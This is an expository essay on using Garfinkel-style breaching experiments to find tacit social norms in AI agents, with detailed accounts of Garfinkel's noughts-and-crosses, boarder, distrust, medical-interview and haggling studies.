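# Finding an AI agent's tacit social norms by studying reactions to violations

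## What reactions to a broken convention could show about an AI agent

On her first morning in a new office, a woman took a mug from the kitchen shelf and made coffee. "Oh," said a colleague, "that's Martin's." Nobody had told her that the mugs had owners, and nobody would have thought to mention it if she had asked about the office's rules at her interview. Her colleagues followed the rule every day but stated it only when somebody broke it.

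Social life depends on many rules like this, and one way to find them is a breaching experiment, in which someone deliberately breaks a convention so that researchers can study how other people react. The American sociologist Harold Garfinkel made the procedure famous in the 1960s, when he had students do things like behave as lodgers in their parents' homes.

The same procedure might serve as a test of AI agents. An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that acts with some independence, for example by joining a group chat, answering customers or editing shared files. The people around it have expectations about proper conduct that they have never written down. Developers write rules for their agents, sometimes at great length, but no document could cover the conventions of every office. An evaluator therefore has some reason to study what happens when a convention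 is broken and an agent is involved. The reactions could show any of three things, which are easily confused: what people expect of agents, what an agent itself enforces, or whether an agent can pick up a norm once someone has corrected it.

### The vocabulary of a breach

A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people repeat mainly because others have repeated it before them. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) takes this definition from the philosopher Ruth Millikan and illustrates it with answering the telephone. Whoever picks up has to say something so that the caller knows someone is there, but many other words would work as well as "hello". English speakers say "hello" because other English speakers do, and if everyone else switched to another word, each of them would have a reason to switch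 too. Carpenters also learn from one another how to cut a joint, but they keep using the method because the joint holds, so it is a skill rather than a convention.

A tacit norm is an expectation about proper conduct that people act on and enforce but do not normally state. Some tacit norms are easy to state when the occasion arises, as with the mug. Others are hard to put into words even then. Almost anyone can tell when a stranger is standing too close, but people who try to state the right distance give different figures or just show it with their hands. Leibo and colleagues reserve the term "implicit norm" for this harder kind. They cite a 1982 study in which Japanese people sat farther apart in conversation than Venezuelans did, with Americans in between. Presumably few of the participants could have stated the rule they were following. Similarly, diners in a country where tipping is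 customary know that leaving nothing is wrong, but would struggle to write down a formula for the right amount.

A breach is an act that violates a convention. It can be deliberate, meaning that a researcher arranged it, or unplanned, as it was with the coffee. Unplanned breaches give messier evidence because nobody has set up a comparison, but nobody involved is pretending.

People who witness a breach often want an explanation, and people who commit one often explain themselves before anyone asks. Sociologists call this explanation an account. *Accounts* (Scott and Lyman, 1968) describes accounts as statements that bridge the gap between what someone did and what others expected, and sorts them into excuses and justifications. An excuse, by their definition as quoted in Poulson (2017), reduces the speaker's responsibility. Someone who used a colleague's mug might say, "I didn't know it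 was his." A justification accepts responsibility but denies that the act was wrong in the circumstances, as in "All the others were dirty." A demand for an account is itself evidence of a broken expectation, because people don't ask for an explanation of unremarkable behavior, such as a new colleague drinking from a mug marked "Visitors".

A sanction is a reaction that penalizes a breach. The penalty may be as slight as a raised eyebrow, a joke at the offender's expense or a silence, or as severe as exclusion or a fine. Leibo and colleagues use the word more broadly to include approval, and they point out that a sanction need not reach the offender. Telling a friend that the president behaved appallingly does nothing to the president, but it teaches the friend what presidents may and may not do. Communities also differ in what counts as a sanction. The anthropologist Jean Briggs, living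 among Inuit people in the far north of Canada, misunderstood repeated warnings about showing emotion in public, and her hosts had to give stronger and stronger ones before she understood. An evaluator who looks only for open rebukes can miss sanctions in the same way.

A repair is a move, such as a clarification, correction, retraction or apology, that deals with trouble in an interaction. The term comes from conversation analysis, the close study of recorded talk. *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) distinguishes who initiates a repair, by pointing to the trouble, from who carries it out. Suppose Anna tells Ben that a meeting is on Tuesday when it is on Wednesday. She may notice the mistake and fix it herself. Ben may say "Tuesday?" and leave her to fix it, or he may say "Wednesday, you mean", which both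 initiates and completes the repair. In a fourth case, Anna gets stuck trying to remember the day and Ben supplies it, so she initiates the repair and he completes it.

Conversation is organised in a way that favours speakers fixing their own trouble. The three authors call this a preference, meaning a feature of how turns at talk follow one another, regardless of what the speakers want. Schegloff, in *The Relevance of Repair to Syntax-for-Conversation*, explains that they chose "repair" over "correction" because the trouble need not involve an error. For example, the noise of a passing lorry can make a correct sentence impossible to hear.

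Researchers who test AI agents extend the term "repair" further, from problems of hearing and understanding to breaches of manners. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026), a benchmark set in simulated group chats, counts as a repair any apology, retraction, change of register or other backing down that follows a sanction. The older distinction between initiating a repair and carrying it out is still worth keeping. An agent that apologises after a rebuke carries out a repair that somebody else initiated. If a moderator deletes the message, the agent has repaired nothing. An agent that notices its own slip and withdraws the message unprompted both initiates the repair and carries it out, and a test that covers only what follows a rebuke will miss this.

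### Two ideas of what a norm is

How much a reaction proves depends on what a norm is, and on that there is no agreement. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society*, defines a social norm by what people expect of one another. Take a rule R, a type of situation S and a population P. R is a social norm in P if enough members of P meet two conditions:

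1. They know that R exists and applies to situations of type S.
2. They prefer to follow R in those situations, on condition that they expect enough others to follow it (an empirical expectation) and believe that enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). Some people also need to believe that others may sanction them.

For Bicchieri, following a norm is conditional on expectations about other people. Someone who cuts a cake into equal slices is following a norm if she does so because she expects others to do the same and thinks they expect it of her. If she would cut equal slices whatever the others did or thought, she is acting on something else, perhaps plain benevolence. Bicchieri also limits the term to situations where self-interest conflicts with the rule. She classes traffic rules and etiquette, where people mostly want to do as others do, as conventions.

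Bicchieri's account of social norms doesn't require anyone to react to a violation. She says that social norms "may not be enforced at all" and that a norm can exist in a population that is not currently following it. One of her examples is the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull described in 1972. They mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and put them in debt, and they hunted alone and in secret to avoid sharing. Norms of reciprocity shaped what they did, but an observer might have had to wait a long time to see anyone break one.

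On this view, reactions can also occur where there is no norm. Bicchieri's example of a mere collective habit is brushing one's teeth in the morning, which people do whether or not they expect others to. A man who announced that he had given it up would still surprise people, but their surprise would show only that they expected him to brush, not that they thought he was obliged to. Reactions can also mislead in what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, where each person privately dislikes a rule and wrongly supposes that the others believe in it. Bicchieri thinks the wearing of veils may sometimes work like this. A rebuke in such a setting could come from someone who would be glad to see the rule go, so it is decent evidence that the norm exists but poor evidence of what that person thinks of it.

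Leibo and colleagues call a behaviour normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. "Conventional" has the same sense here as it did with "hello". People disapprove of littering in parks, for example, largely because other people do. The pattern must also be generic in scope, meaning that it holds across a large group of strangers. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026), which restates the theory, calls norms "inseparable from sanctioning".

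They also give sanctions a precise form. Let *m* be an actor's memory, *o* the situation it faces and *a* something it might do. Now change the memory in one respect, so that on at least one occasion when somebody did *a*, somebody else responded with a signal *s*, and call the changed memory *m′*. In slightly simplified notation, the actor is sensitive to *s* as a sanction if

p(*a* | *o*, *m′*) < p(*a* | *o*, *m*)

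The inequality means that remembering the response makes the actor less likely to do *a*, even if the rebuke was directed at someone else. It contains no term for pain, reward or belief, so it applies to a language model as readily as to a person. This is to be expected, because the theory models people as if each had a language model in the brain.

If this is what norms are, reactions are close to definitive evidence of them. A researcher who establishes that people in some setting regularly disapprove of an act, and do so by precedent, has found a norm. Leibo and colleagues describe a road with a posted limit of 65 miles per hour on which everyone drives at 75. If a driver obeys the sign, the driver behind may honk, which reveals a norm that contradicts the written rule. The evidence still falls a little short of proof, because one honk is not a pattern and the driver behind may simply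 be late. The observer also has to recognise a sanction when it comes, which took Briggs some time.

The two accounts differ when everyone in a department believes that the others expect punctuality, but nobody reacts at all when someone comes in late. Bicchieri can say that a norm exists there, while for Leibo and colleagues there is at most a convention. A breaching experiment would find no reaction whichever account is right. The Ik are less of a problem for the sanctioning account than they seem. Its defenders can reply that anyone who openly refused to share would have been sanctioned, and that a deliberate breach would have revealed this. That reply seems fair, and it is also a good argument for breaking rules rather than only watching people keep them.

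The sanctioning account is more convenient than Bicchieri's for testing AI agents, because an evaluator can record what an agent does without deciding whether it has beliefs or preferences, but this does not make the account true. Bicchieri's account does not exclude machines, because she treats beliefs and preferences as dispositions, which show in what someone would do if circumstances changed. An evaluator can change the circumstances, for example by telling an agent that hardly anyone in the group still follows the rule, and see whether the agent keeps following it.

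### Whose norms a reaction reveals

An evaluator can build a test around a breach in three ways, which differ in who breaks the convention and whose behaviour the evaluator records.

In one design, the agent breaks a convention and the evaluator studies how people react. Their reactions show which norms people hold agents to, but nothing about the agent's own norms, since people would also react to a ticket machine that printed insults. Expectations also depend on roles. Leibo and colleagues observe that an act may suit a judge but not a litigant, or that people may permit it to a child but not to an adult, and "AI agent" may well be becoming a role of its own. The evaluator therefore needs a human baseline, in which a person commits the same breach. If people object just as much to the person, they are objecting to the act, whereas if they object only to the machine, the norm is about machines.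 A compliant control, identical to the breach trial except that the agent keeps the convention, also helps because some people will object to an agent's presence however well it behaves.

In a different design, a person or another agent breaks the convention while the evaluator watches how the agent under test responds. This shows which norms the agent enforces. It might reproach the offender, refuse to continue or report the matter to a moderator. It might also normalise the breach by interpreting it as something familiar, such as treating an insult as a joke. An agent that objects to rudeness may still be rude itself. Silence is hard to interpret, because the agent may have missed the breach, or noticed it but treated it as acceptable, or its developers may have trained it not to criticise users. On the strict definition that Leibo and colleagues give, one agent's habit of objecting is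 only a disposition to sanction, which could become a norm if enough others shared it.

The remaining design tests the agent's ability to learn. The agent breaks a local convention, the group sanctions it, and the evaluator scores what the agent does next. The norm belongs to the group, and in a controlled test the evaluator has chosen it and kept it from the agent, so the test doesn't uncover an unknown norm. It measures whether a rebuke makes the agent less likely to repeat the breach, which is roughly what the inequality above describes. Jacniacki and Bilski use this design with opposing pairs of norms, so that one simulated group wants a bare emoji in response to a useful post and another finds a bare emoji dismissive. An agent that always writes a polite reply will do well in one group and badly in the other without having learned anything in either.

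Conventions this local are not norms in the strict sense used by Leibo and colleagues, who reserve the word for rules that bind strangers. They do accept that small-group patterns help decide what is appropriate inside the group. Reactions are also hard to interpret. An agent that goes quiet after a rebuke may have grasped the rule, or it may only have become less likely to say anything.

Outside the laboratory, a single incident can provide several kinds of evidence. Suppose an agent posts an unwelcome message in a volunteers' forum, the members scold it, it scolds them back, and an hour later it apologises. The members' scolding is evidence of what they expect from agents, and the agent's retort is evidence of what it enforces. The apology is only weak evidence that the agent has learned the forum's rule. A better test is whether it follows the rule the next time it has a chance to break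 it.

### Why an evaluator would not simply ask

The obvious alternative, asking the agent what its norms are, has a poor record with people, although an evaluator could cover a thousand topics this way in an afternoon.

People hold norms they cannot explain. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues asked participants about acts such as eating one's dead pet dog, or cleaning a toilet in private with the national flag. As Leibo and colleagues retell it, many participants condemned the acts, gave reasons, dropped each reason when it conflicted with the story, and ended up laughing or stammering, but did not change their verdict. People also invent reasons without knowing it. The clearest cases are split-brain patients. When the right hemisphere prompts an action, the verbal left hemisphere sees the action and immediately produces a plausible, confident and false explanation.

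Even when people can state their norms, those statements may not predict their behaviour well. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, reports that personal beliefs about what one ought to do, including beliefs about honesty acquired in childhood, tend not to correlate with behaviour. Beliefs about what one's group approves of correlate better, but people can be wrong about their group. When researchers interviewed landlords in Oregon in the early 1970s, all said they would rent to an unmarried couple but estimated that only half of other landlords would.

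A breach reveals beliefs and preferences that a question does not. In *The Rules We Live By*, Bicchieri imagines asking a habitually truthful man whether he would keep telling the truth in a world where everyone lied. He would probably have to work out an answer on the spot, because he has never thought about it. Such beliefs and preferences become visible, to him and to others, when something goes against them.

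How closely a language model's answers about its norms match its conduct is an empirical question, but there are reasons to doubt the match. A model trained on a great deal of writing about manners can state a rule when asked, but it may not follow that rule in conversation. Jacniacki and Bilski score behaviour for this reason. They cite earlier work in which models that did very well on questions about a third person's false beliefs did poorly when the same problem came up in the first person. Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, that agents bring social assumptions from their training, and that what they do depends on how those assumptions interact with the social setting. An interview is an unusual setting, with one questioner, no group and nothing at stake, so a model's answers there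 may not show how it behaves elsewhere.

Asking is still useful. If Bicchieri is right, telling a norm from a shared habit requires finding out what people expect of one another, and the usual way to do that is to ask them. Breaking conventions deliberately is slow, tests one convention at a time, and can annoy or deceive people who never agreed to take part. But an evaluator who uses both methods can catch mismatches between what an agent says and how it reacts. For example, an agent might say it has no objection to interruptions, then turn curt with a user who has interrupted it three times, which an interview alone would not reveal.

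## Garfinkel's breaching experiments, 1963 to 1967

In *A Conception of, and Experiments with, "Trust"*, Garfinkel (1963) proposed studying stable social arrangements by first finding out how to disrupt them, whereas sociologists usually look for whatever keeps them going. He reasoned that a researcher who knows how to confuse people also knows something about how they ordinarily avoid confusion. A Russian version of the paper was published in 2009 as *Концепция и экспериментальные исследования «доверия» как условия стабильных согласованных действий*.

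Garfinkel began with games, whose rules anyone can look up, and then moved on to shops, family homes and a medical-school interview. The game study is by far the best documented, and one of its results affects how to interpret all the other studies.

### What players expect of one another

Someone who sits down to noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe in the United States) takes it that there are nine cells and two players, and that the players take turns. In Garfinkel's analysis she has three expectations about possibilities like these:

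1. She expects to keep to them whatever she happens to want, and whether or not they help her to win.
2. She expects them to bind the other player exactly as they bind her.
3. She expects the other player to expect all this of her, just as she expects it of him.

These are the constitutive expectancies, and the rules they attach to are the basic rules of the game. Players also follow preference rules for choices the basic rules leave open. In chess, for example, White may open with a pawn or a knight. Watson (2009), in *Constitutive Practices and Garfinkel's Notion of Trust*, gives an example from mixed doubles in tennis. The basic rules allow a player to hit the ball hard at an opponent's body, but in club play a man is not supposed to do this to a woman. If he does, the umpire will let the shot stand and everyone will think less of him, but they will still know what game they are playing.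 Breaking a basic rule does more damage because the other players can no longer be sure what is going on.

Garfinkel says that people "trust" one another when they deal with each other on the basis of the three expectancies. This is narrower than everyday trust. Watson explains that a player has to trust only that the other is committed to the same activity, is competent at it and assumes the same in return, so two chess players who detest each other can still trust each other in this sense. Garfinkel holds that a breach causes confusion only if each player regards the other as a member of the same community, playing the same game. Nobody accuses a cat of cheating when it knocks a bishop off the board, because the cat isn't a player. *The Development of Garfinkel's "Trust" Argument from 1947 to 1967* (Turowetz and Rawls, 2021) describes the condition as a minimum of equality and reciprocity,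 without which people cannot make sense of each other. It is an open question whether people extend this sort of trust to an AI agent, and the answer will affect how they react when an agent breaks a rule.

Garfinkel looked for a game whose written rules covered everything that could go wrong, and did not find one. Chess seemed the best candidate. On his turn, he would sometimes swap identical pieces on the board, which left the position unchanged, and then make his move. His opponents were taken aback and tried to stop him. They insisted that the swap was illegal, though they weren't certain, and before the next game they made him promise not to do anything this time. When he asked, they could not name the rule he had broken or explain to their own satisfaction what was wrong. One said it reminded him of the Harlem Globetrotters, whose games he had never considered real basketball. So even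 a game with an elaborate rulebook depends on tacit norms, and Garfinkel thought that every list of basic rules ends with an unwritten "et cetera".

Garfinkel listed the qualities that make an event seem ordinary. It seems typical and reasonably likely, resembles earlier events, has a cause and a purpose, and is morally in order. An event that violates people's expectations lacks some of these qualities, and people try to normalise it by finding an interpretation that supplies them. In one trial, the experimenter put his mark on a line of the tic-tac-toe grid instead of in a cell. Some players had already classified the mark as a misplaced move, so they told him not to be silly and to put it in a cell. Others couldn't classify it and asked him what he was playing.

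### Moving the other player's mark

For the main study, 67 of Garfinkel's students played noughts and crosses with 253 people aged from 5 to 65, including relatives, friends and strangers. The student asked the player to go first. After the player made a mark, the student erased it, redrew it in another cell and then made their own mark, without giving any sign that this was unusual. Afterwards the students wrote down what the player had said and done, and asked how the player had felt.

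A simple coding scheme recorded, yes or no, whether the student reported seeing each of these reactions in a player: surprise, bewilderment, annoyance or anger, a smile or laugh, suspicion or a demand for an explanation, or some other reaction. Garfinkel then graded how disturbed each player had been. Players who showed no reaction, or only laughed or looked surprised, counted as undisturbed or slightly disturbed. The higher grades required combinations of reactions. In the Russian text, strong disturbance means surprise together with bewilderment, laughter and suspicion, but not anger. This definition is odd because laughter is also a sign of little or no disturbance, and it may come from a numbering error.

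Of the 253 players, 240 (94.9%) reacted in some way, and the proportion hardly varied with age. Most (77.9%) immediately tried to find out what was going on: 131 asked for or demanded an explanation, and 66 accused or criticised the student. Young children tended to accuse, but none of the twenty players aged 12 to 17 did. Most (72.7%) held the student responsible ("you're playing wrong"), 7.9% blamed themselves, and the rest thought that both could have been playing properly but weren't. Some players took revenge by moving marks too.

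It isn't surprising that players reacted when an opponent erased their mark. A more interesting table sorts the 247 players Garfinkel had enough information to classify by what they thought the student was doing. One group behaved as if nothing needed explaining, or said that the student was trying out a new way to play. A second group decided that it wasn't really noughts and crosses but didn't settle on another game. They suspected a practical joke, a psychological test, a comment on their intelligence or a veiled sexual advance. A third group said that the student was cheating at noughts and crosses.

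| What the player took the move to be | Players | No or slight disturbance | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a new game | 30 | 86.7% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| Not noughts and crosses, but no other game either | 114 | 30.7% | 40.4% | 28.9% |
| Cheating at noughts and crosses | 103 | 19.4% | 31.1% | 49.5% |

All 247 people met with the same breach, but strong disturbance was fifteen times as common among the players who held to the old rules as among those who assumed a new game. This is the study's main result, because it shows that the act alone does not explain the differences between the three rows. A player who assumes a new game no longer has an expectation for the move to violate, while one who stays in the old game has to fit the move into rules that exclude it. So a strong reaction is good evidence that someone is applying a norm, but a mild reaction is ambiguous, since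 the person may not care about the norm or may have decided that it does not apply. This ambiguity would be hard to avoid with AI agents. A user who concludes that a chatbot is malfunctioning stops applying her usual expectations to it, so a mild reaction is weak evidence of what she expects from a chatbot that works.

Garfinkel tested the pattern with a chi-squared test, which measures how far the counts depart from those expected by chance if interpretation and disturbance were unrelated. The Russian text gives a value of 55.43 with 6 degrees of freedom. The 6 must be a mistake, because a table of three rows and three columns has (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4. The other tables on disturbance have three rows and four columns, for which 6 is correct, so somebody may have copied the number from one of them. The translation also gives 36 undisturbed players in the second group, but the totals add up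 only with 35. Neither error changes the conclusion, because the corrected counts give a chi-squared of about 55.4, well above the threshold for a probability below one in a thousand, which is 18.5 with 4 degrees of freedom and 22.5 with 6.

The test can't show whether players' interpretations affected their moods or the reverse, because Garfinkel did not assign people to interpretations. A placid person may be readier to believe in a new game, and someone who is already angry may be readier to call the student a cheat. The same student reported both the player's mood and the player's interpretation, and some students asked about the interpretation only after revealing the trick. The 247 games were not fully independent, since each student supplied several. The association is so strong that it would probably survive these problems.

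Garfinkel also concluded that disturbance did not depend on age, on acquaintance or on whether the two players were of the same sex. The figures support his conclusions about acquaintance and sex. For example, strangers and family members were strongly disturbed at almost the same rate (32.7% and 33.3%). His conclusion about age is more doubtful, because 48% of the players under 18 were strongly disturbed, compared with 29% of the adults, and he remarks that the procedure confused young children more reliably.

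### From games to ordinary life

The adults in the study could usually give up the game without harming their relationship with the student. Garfinkel took this as a reason to stop using games. Watson quotes him as calling a game an "encapsulated episode". It has an agreed beginning and end, and players can return to the ordinary world outside it. People can't step out of ordinary life in the same way, and few of its rules are known in advance.

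Garfinkel thought the three constitutive expectancies nevertheless apply in everyday life. He replaced the rules of a game with assumptions described by the philosopher Alfred Schutz. People assume, for example, that things are what they appear to be, that someone standing where they stand would see what they see, and that both parties to a conversation can ignore their differences for the purpose at hand. Each person makes these assumptions, expects others to make them, and expects that others expect the same of them. Garfinkel (1964), in *Studies in the Routine Grounds of Everyday Activities*, called them background expectancies. He revised the article as a chapter of his book *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), and the chapter has appeared in Russian as *Исследование привычных оснований повседневных действий*. He says in the chapter that people use these expectancies all the time but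 can say little or nothing when asked what they are.

One of his examples is a conversation between a student and his wife. The student told her that their four-year-old son, Dana, had managed to put a penny in a parking meter without being picked up. She asked whether he had taken Dana to the record shop. Her question would have baffled a stranger. She had inferred from the parking meter that her husband had stopped somewhere with Dana in the car, and she knew her husband had been to the record shop that day. He understood her at once and replied that he and Dana had stopped at the shoe repair shop. Neither stated the reasoning, and each relied on the other to supply it.

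Garfinkel argued that to cause real confusion, a researcher has to close off the ways out that the noughts-and-crosses players had found. The person must be unable to treat the breach as a game, a joke or an experiment, and must have too little time to work out a new interpretation and nobody else to confirm one. They can then only try to fit the breach into everyday life as usual, which should fail. His students tried the first everyday procedures as unsupervised homework, with no guarantee that any of these conditions held, and he called the results demonstrations rather than experiments.

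### Asking for the meaning of plain remarks

Twenty-three students submitted 25 reports of conversations in which they had insisted that a friend or acquaintance clarify ordinary remarks. *Researching the Real World* (Harvey, 2012) reprints the best-known case in English. A woman told a student in her car pool that she had had a flat tyre on the way to work. The student asked, "What do you mean, you had a flat tyre?" The woman looked stunned for a moment, then answered with hostility that a flat tyre was a flat tyre and that the question was crazy.

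Other people put up with the questioning for longer. When one student questioned his fiancée about the words she was using, she first tried to repair the conversation, answering for a minute and a half as if the questions were reasonable. Then she demanded an account of his behaviour, asking why he was questioning her and repeating this two or three times. When she got none, she grew nervous, told him to stop, hid behind a magazine and finally refused to speak, imposing a sanction by withdrawing. In another case, someone asked after a student's girlfriend and had to explain what he meant. He then offered an account on the student's behalf by asking whether he was ill.

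The students' questions were phrased as requests for repair, but the speakers saw nothing to repair, so the requests themselves needed explaining. From this Garfinkel inferred a background expectancy that he called the congruency of relevances. People expect each other to fill in what a remark leaves out and to put aside personal differences that don't matter for the moment. When a student asked a friend what "late" meant, the friend came close to stating this expectancy himself, protesting that everyone, including the student, understood what he was saying.

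Sometimes the reaction exposed a more specific convention. One man waved cheerfully and asked a student how he was. The student replied, "How am I with regard to what?" and suggested health, money and studies. The man turned red, lost his temper, and said that he had only been trying to be polite and frankly didn't care how the student was. Presumably he would not have explained that the question was only a courtesy if the student had answered it in the usual way.

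The procedure didn't always work. When a husband asked his wife, the experimenter, whether she had dropped off his shirts that day, she asked which shirts he meant, and whether "dropping off" meant taking them to a laundry or giving them to the poor. He was puzzled, then angry, then patient, and suggested that they start again. Finally he began to treat the exchange as a game, which he seemed to enjoy, and told her to answer only yes or no. He asked whether she had seen the dirty shirts he had left in the kitchen, and whether she had picked them up and put them in the car. She couldn't think of a way to complicate these questions, so she had to answer them, and she felt that the experiment had broken down. Her husband had repaired the conversation by asking yes-or-no questions, and had made sense of her behaviour by treating it as a game.

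The 25 reports show that the expectation exists and that some people will enforce it against friends and spouses over a trivial remark. They don't show how often people became angry or how many found a way out as the husband did, because Garfinkel chose these cases as typical and did not count the outcomes.

In a related procedure, also in the 1963 paper, Garfinkel had students go into shops and treat other customers as staff. This violated the assumption that other people would see a situation as you do if they were in your place. Most of the customers corrected the mistake ("I'm not a saleswoman, she's over there"), then grew angry or walked off when the student ignored the correction. In a university club, a graduate student demanded a table from a distinguished physicist who was waiting for someone. He protested and looked at his watch, then led her to a table, pulled out a chair and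 bowed slightly. An observer coding only his behavior would conclude that he had accepted the role. He explained afterwards that he had wanted to get rid of her, had wondered whether she was mad, and had hoped she would give him no more trouble if he did as she wanted.

### Behaving like a boarder

Garfinkel first asked students to spend fifteen minutes to an hour at home only watching what went on, as if they were boarders. Thirty-three reported back, and one wrote that a short, stout man had come in, kissed him on the cheek and asked how school was. Without the family's shared history to interpret events, the students noticed bickering and bad table manners, and many insisted that this was not a true picture of their home.

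He then asked the students to act like boarders for the same length of time. They were to be polite and reserved, use formal address, and speak only when spoken to. In five of the 49 cases the student refused. Four were afraid to try, and the fifth did not want to upset a mother with a weak heart.

In forty cases the family reacted as Garfinkel expected. The reports were full of astonishment and anger. Family members demanded to know what the matter was, and whether the student was sick, had been expelled or had gone out of his mind. When one son asked his mother, in front of her friends, whether he might have a snack from the refrigerator, she told him that he had been eating snacks there for years without asking. When students didn't explain their behavior, their families attributed it to causes such as overwork, illness or another quarrel with a girlfriend. If the student did nothing to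 confirm the explanation, the family imposed sanctions. Relatives mocked the politeness ("Certainly, Mr Herzberg!"), told each other to ignore the offender, or threatened to treat him the same way. One father said that if his son couldn't treat his mother decently, he had better move out.

Students put things right every time by admitting that it had been an assignment, but this rarely amused anyone. One sister, speaking coldly for the whole family, asked for no more experiments and said, "We're not rats, you know." Some families and students were left unsure which of the student's remarks had been part of the act. Many students had also grown angry in return and slipped back into familiar quarrels.

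According to Garfinkel, the students breached the expectancy that people share a knowledge of their relationships and use it to interpret what they say to one another. Asking permission to open the refrigerator is considerate from a lodger, but from a son it sounds like an insult or a sign of illness. This explanation is persuasive, but the assignment changed several things at once, and only some of the reactions show which change caused offence. The mother of the snacking student objected to the request for permission, and another mother was furious that her daughter spoke only when spoken to. Where a report says only that the family found the student rude, the broken rule might concern formality, silence, distance or the suddenness of the change.

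The remaining four attempts failed. Two families took the performance as a joke from the beginning and kept doing so whatever the student did. A third decided that something must be behind it but was not interested in what. In the fourth, the parents remarked that their daughter was being too nice and must want something, and that they would soon hear what it was. These families probably had much the same expectations about politeness between relatives as the other forty, but the breach could not reveal them because each family normalised the conduct, and nobody thought the student was seriously treating them as strangers.

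In some of the homes where the procedure worked, relatives also joked at first. They played along for a while, then got angry at the student for not knowing when to stop. An observer who left after five minutes would have recorded the joking and missed the anger. Any test that allows a person or an AI agent only one response to a breach could miss later reactions in the same way.

### Acting on distrust

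In another assignment, described in the 1964 article and the 1967 book, students had to talk with someone while assuming that hidden motives lay behind everything the person said, and to act on that assumption. This violated the expectancy that people and things are as they appear unless there is reason to doubt it. Garfinkel predicted that the other person would demand an explanation and, since there could be none, become angry. He expected the student to be embarrassed.

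Of the 35 cases, only two involved strangers. The other students feared losing control and chose friends, roommates or relatives. One of the two students who chose strangers boarded a bus and kept asking the driver to assure her that it would go down the street she wanted. He told her several times that it would, then shouted loudly enough for all the passengers to hear that he had already told her once, and asked how many times he had to say it. She fled to the back of the bus, her nerve gone and her face burning, and hated the assignment.

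Friends and relatives, who had something to lose, reacted less abruptly. They complained that the student was treating them badly for no reason, but many also tried to explain themselves and make peace, and showed open anger only when that failed. One married student hinted to her husband that she doubted his account of a late evening at work and a poker game the week before. He asked, with some sarcasm, what was troubling her, since the conversation would make more sense if he knew too. When she only stared at him, he became gentle and attentive. She then confessed to the experiment. He went off unhappy and remained suspicious for the rest of the evening, and the next day he admitted that the episode had shaken his idea of her.

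Garfinkel's prediction about the students was mostly wrong. Few of those who worked with friends or family reported any embarrassment. Some felt hated, and then truly angry, when they played someone whom others hated. To everyone's surprise, many enjoyed the exercise. One student said that staying distrustful took so much effort that she couldn't follow the conversation, and that she couldn't imagine how her friends might be deceiving her when they were talking about such trivial things. Her difficulty is also evidence for the expectancy, because assuming by default that people mean what they say frees listeners to attend to what is being said.

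### The faked medical-school interview

In his most elaborate procedure, Garfinkel tried to meet all three of his conditions for confusion. He interviewed 28 premedical students at the University of California, Los Angeles, individually for three hours each. He posed as a representative of an East Coast medical school who wanted to learn why admission interviews were so stressful. The cover story made it hard for the students to dismiss what followed as a game.

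For the first hour he asked the students how a good applicant should behave in an interview and what he should avoid. He then offered to play a recording that he said was of a real interview but had in fact fabricated, and all of them were eager to hear it. The boorish applicant made grammatical mistakes, dodged questions, contradicted the interviewer, boasted and ran down other schools. The students' assessments were scathing. One objected to the applicant's smoking, his slangy way of saying yes, his evasiveness and the way he pressured the interviewer at the end. Just hearing a stranger break the norms for such interviews had led this student to list them.

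Garfinkel then began the breach by giving each student facts about the applicant that contradicted the assessment the student had just made. Students who thought the applicant came from a poor family were told that his father was vice-president of a firm that made pneumatic doors for trains and buses. Those who thought he got on badly with people were told that he had raised $32,000 for a hospital from thirty wealthy donors. Garfinkel also said that the applicant had been admitted and had done well. He told the student that the school's interviewer, a "Dr Gardner", and six psychiatrists had found the applicant well-mannered, poised and sincere, and that nearly all the other students, for example 28 out of 30, agreed. The student then heard the recording again and gave a second assessment.

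The deception was meant to breach the expectancy that what "everybody knows" is a sound basis for judgement and action. Twenty-five of the 28 students fell for it. They normalised the facts about the applicant's record by suggesting that his father must have made him get a job, that the donors would have given anyway, and that his excellent marks made up for an inferiority complex. The testimonials were harder to explain away, and the students hesitated, fell silent or said that they were completely lost. One wondered whether he or the interviewer was a little mad. Another, on hearing that 36 of 37 students disagreed with him, said that he ought to go home, look in the mirror and have a talk with himself.

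Almost three quarters of the noughts-and-crosses players had blamed the experimenter. Many of the interviewees blamed themselves, probably because everyone else's agreement had left them nobody else to blame. Seven could not resolve the contradiction and were severely distressed. Five decided that the school had admitted a good man and five that it had admitted a boor, though none of these ten entirely gave up their first impression. Three others suffered in silence because they had privately concluded it was an experiment and thought they could help most by sticking to their opinions. Garfinkel also describes three who fitted no pattern, so his descriptions account for 23 of the 25. The three students who saw through the deception showed no confusion during the interview, so once again people who had left the field did not reveal the norm.

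When Garfinkel revealed the truth, 22 of the 28 were visibly relieved. Seven needed convincing and asked whether he was calling it a deception only to make them feel better.

In the 1967 chapter, Garfinkel adds two correlations between the students' anxiety and their commitment to the accepted facts about getting into medical school. The correlation was near zero before the students received the contradictory material (r = 0.026) and strong after they had tried and failed to normalise it (r = 0.751). He had argued that the people most attached to an order would suffer most from its disruption, and the correlations fit this closely. But he warned that his scoring was crude, that he had made serious errors in designing and running the study, and that the argument was after the fact. He wrote that no one should treat the figures as findings under any circumstances, which seems right given that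 the study had 28 people and no comparison group.

### A rule that the shops did not enforce

One assignment in the 1967 chapter, in which Garfinkel sent students to haggle over goods with fixed prices, turned out quite differently. Sociologists of the time held that the rule of one price for everyone was part of the institution of contract and that people had absorbed it. If so, the students should have felt fear and shame, and the sales staff should have been anxious or annoyed. Garfinkel asked 68 students to try once, on an item costing two dollars or less, and another 67 to try six times, including three times on items costing fifty dollars or more.

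Very few of the sales staff showed any anxiety, and only one became angry. The students felt nearly all the fear, and it was worst before they spoke. Of those who had to try only once, 21% refused or gave up partway, compared with 3% of those who had to try six times. Most students who made several attempts were enjoying themselves by the third.

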